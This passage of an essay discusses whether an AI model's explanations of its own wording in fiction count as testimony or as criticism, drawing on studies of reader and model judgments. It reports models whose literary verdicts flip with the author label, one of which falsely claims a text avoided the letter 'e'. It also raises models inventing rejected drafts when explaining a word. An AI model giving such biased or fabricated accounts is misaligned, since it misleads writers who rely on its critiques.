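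If readers value a story in this way, they care about testimony. Good criticism can show them that the stopped clock is effective, but not that someone was telling them something about grief. Chiang says that ChatGPT has no more intention to communicate than a phone's autocomplete. Some models do appear to work towards a rhyme, which autocomplete doesn't, but that is very different from wanting to tell a reader something.

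Wimsatt and Beardsley would reply that Chiang has confused poems with practical messages. They agreed that a practical message succeeds only if we correctly infer the sender's intention, but denied that this is true of poetry. The distinction seems right for the fan letter but less clear for an elegy by a grieving son. Many readers would feel cheated if they learned no one had died, though the poem would be no worse as verse.

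Experiments can test whether beliefs about the author affect how readers respond, though not what readers ought to value. *Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) analysed responses from 254 Americans who had read one of two 200-word stories, both written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Some readers saw a human author's name, some saw Claude named as the author, and the rest saw no author line.

| Author line | Average rating, out of 7 | Typical guess at the writing time |
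|---|---|---|
| Human author | 4.72 | 148 minutes |
| Claude | 4.52 | 6 minutes |
| None | 4.37 | 75 minutes |

The differences in ratings were small enough to be due to chance, although the study could have missed a small effect. The differences in estimated time were very large. Readers who thought a story had taken longer also tended to enjoy it more, with a correlation of 0.29 overall and 0.37 among those who knew Claude had written it. This could equally mean that people enjoy a story more when they believe someone worked hard on it, or that they assume someone worked hard on a story when they enjoy it.

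Some evidence supports the second explanation. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reports that when people love AI-generated art, they think a human made it. One of its studies reanalyses earlier data from 230 people who rated ten poems, half of them by ChatGPT 3.5, with no information about who wrote them. Only after rating each poem did they guess whether a human or a program had written it. If liking a poem leads people to think a person wrote it, they may read intention into any text they admire.

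These experiments varied or measured what readers believed about the author. None of them showed readers a model's explanation of its wording, so we don't know whether "I wanted the clock to look neglected" would make anyone like Ruth's sentence more. An experimenter could test this by showing readers the sentence with this explanation, with the same point worded as a critic's comment, or on its own.

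### When writers find out what they praised

An experiment by Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, made 21 writers reconsider their own reasons. The researchers asked 28 trained writers, nearly all from creative writing programmes, to write passages of 200 to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, and gave models the same task. The writers and 131 people without this training then judged pairs of passages without knowing that some came from models. No writer judged a pair that included their own passage.

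| How the model learned the author's style | Trained writers who preferred the model's passage | Other readers who preferred the model's passage |
|---|---|---|
| From 20 extracts in the prompt | 17.3% | 56.0% |
| From further training on the author's books | 62.2% | 68.9% |

The figures are the percentages of pairs in which most judges preferred the model's passage. Three writers or five other readers judged each pair. The extra training used only GPT-4o and 30 of the 50 authors, so the two rows don't cover exactly the same models and passages. We also can't judge from short imitations who would write the better novel.

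The judges had to explain their preferences by pointing to the text. One judge, a writer, praised a model's passage in the style of Marilynne Robinson for the rhythm of its repeated clauses, beginning "The wind was dying, the sun was sinking". The comment is good criticism because it identifies a real pattern and describes its effect. The writer made it without access to whatever had produced that pattern.

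Trained writers also agreed with one another much more than the other readers did. They scored between 0.41 and 0.67, and the other readers between 0.07 and 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) reports a similar gap between 516 general readers and 28 trained ones, though the 28 may be the same people in both studies. So a reason that convinces one reader may not convince another, particularly if neither has had much practice.

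A few weeks later, the researchers told the writers which passages had come from models and read their explanations back to them. Some writers then doubted their criteria. One thought they had been "looking primarily for just readability" and might have favoured what was easier over what was more distinctive. The writer may have discovered something true about their earlier judgement, or the interview may have prompted the explanation. Others said the value of writing lay in the process and the intention, and one described writing as "a way of seeing or a way of thinking".

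The interview did not change the text, so if the repeated clauses were effective before it, they were still effective afterward. But a writer can admire them and, without contradiction, care that nobody was thinking while writing them. Trained readers in *Creating a digital poet* (2026) could not tell its poems from human ones. The paper concludes that at least part of a poem's perceived value comes from the text and its reception, which leaves open whether another part depends on who made it.

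### Models' praise depends on the byline

If Ruth uses a model's reasons only as criticism, she still needs to know whether the model is a good critic. Haverals and Martin tested this with Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells the same story of a quarrel on a bus in 99 styles. For each of 30 styles, 556 people and 13 models chose between Queneau's version, in English translation, and one by GPT-4. Some saw no author labels, some saw correct ones and some saw swapped ones.

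| Labels | People who chose GPT-4's version | Models that chose GPT-4's version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped | 61.5% | 64.1% |

Swapping the labels moved the people's choices by 13.7 percentage points and the models' by 34.3. The models also had to explain their choices, and their explanations often changed with the labels. One exercise required avoiding the letter "e". GPT-4's attempt contained nine of them, yet GPT-4o Mini defended it for "effectively omitting" the letter. For a passage in Cockney dialect, models praised the translation's phonetic spelling when it was labeled as human-written, but called the same spelling "caricatured" or "nearly incomprehensible" when it was labeled as AI-written.

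In a larger experiment with 14 models, the researchers compared 5,846 pairs of explanations. In each pair, one model explained its choice between the same two texts, once with correct labels and once with the labels swapped. The model changed its choice in 32.5% of pairs. Some of these changes could be ordinary inconsistency, but the overall shift in the results implies that about nine in ten favoured whichever text had the human label.

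Models were more consistent when commenting on clarity than on formal rules. When both of a model's explanations commented on whether the texts followed a formal rule, the comment switched sides 30.1% of the time, compared with 9.0% for comments on clarity. This is a little surprising, because a formal rule is the easiest thing to check. Ruth can do it by counting the letters, which the models apparently didn't do.

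### The same question in a fresh session

Ruth can now try a test that nobody could run on a human author. She opens a new conversation with the same model, pastes in her page, says another writer wrote it, and asks why that writer chose "twenty past four". Suppose the model again replies that the time is uneventful and keeps the clock from seeming ominous.

The explanation evidently didn't require knowing how the first conversation produced the phrase. But as Adair and Spinner argued about people, agreement doesn't prove that the first explanation was a guess. The fresh session also runs the same model, so it may find the right explanation by predicting what it would have written itself.

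Agreement between the two sessions also doesn't give Ruth two independent opinions. If the model tends to favor stopped clocks, as some models favor lighthouses, both sessions may praise the clock. She would get a better second opinion from another person, or at least from a model made by another developer.

If the replies differ, the cause could be any of several things.

| What happens | Possible explanation | What Ruth can do |
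|---|---|---|
| Each session praises something different | Sampling produces varied answers | Ask both sessions several times |
| The first praises the clock and the fresh one calls it a cliché | The model responds differently to its own line and someone else's | Decide whether the clock is a cliché |
| Only the first mentions her train | Only the first had seen that message | Show the fresh session the earlier messages |
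| The first claims to have rejected "midnight" | It wrote a draft in its reasoning, or it invented one | Look for a draft and ignore the claim if there isn't one |

Suppose she asks ten times in each session. If eight replies in the first and seven in the second mention the uneventful time, she has no evidence of a difference. If nine replies in the first mention her train and none in the second do, the gap is too large to be chance, but it could arise because the second session lacks the message about the train. She can then paste the earlier messages into a new session as quoted text. If the replies there also mention the train, the model could have got its answer in the first session by rereading the conversation. The answer may still be true, and she can test it by deleting the mention of the train and asking for the sentence again.

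She has to paste the messages as a quotation. If she restored the conversation with the sentence as the model's own reply, she would in effect be asking the first session again.

Even if the two sessions otherwise have the same information, they have been told different things about who wrote the sentence. Haverals and Martin's results suggest that this alone could change the criticism. Ruth can test for this effect by writing a sentence herself, such as "The calendar still said March", and presenting it to a third session as the model's work. If the model explains why it chose March as confidently as it explained the clock, being told that it wrote something is enough to produce such an explanation.

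No published study seems to have made exactly this comparison with creative writing. The comparison couldn't show whether the model was introspecting, but a difference that remained after all these checks would give researchers a reason to examine the model's internal workings.

### Who answers for the word?

Ruth can finish her story before that research is done. Suppose she remembers that the father in the story used to get home from work at about twenty past four. She keeps the phrase because the clock now marks the time his daughter used to wait for, which is almost the opposite of the model's reason. If a reader asks why the clock stopped then, Ruth can explain why the phrase is in the finished story, but not why the model suggested it.

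She can take responsibility for the phrase in a way the model can't. She decided to publish it, and she can defend it, change it or admit it was a mistake. The model could produce a defence for anyone who asked, but it might produce a different one the next day, and it can't withdraw the story.

People can adopt words they didn't compose. Chiang points out that people happily send printed greeting cards but would feel dishonest copying the verse out in their own handwriting. The sender of a card means the message without claiming to have written it. Ruth can mean every word of her story and still mislead readers who assume that she thought of the clock. One writer Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed said that people buy a book expecting "another mind at work on the other side".

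*What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) describes a tendency among writers not to disclose their use of AI, though readers expect them to. Knowing where a text came from may also affect the person revising it. In *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025), researchers had authors edit scientific abstracts written by people or by AI. In interviews, the authors indicated that knowing the source made them feel more accountable for both. However, telling them the source made little difference to how they edited the AI's abstracts. Scientific abstracts are also very different from fiction, so these findings may not apply to creative writing.

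However carefully Ruth chooses, she may be unable to vouch for a sentence's originality. Chiang compares using these programs to plagiarism without the guilt, because the user can't tell what is being copied. If the sentence about the clock closely follows one in a published novel, the model's explanation about uneventful times is unlikely to mention it. Ruth can search for the sentence before she publishes, since she will be the one who has to apologise if a reader finds the novel first.
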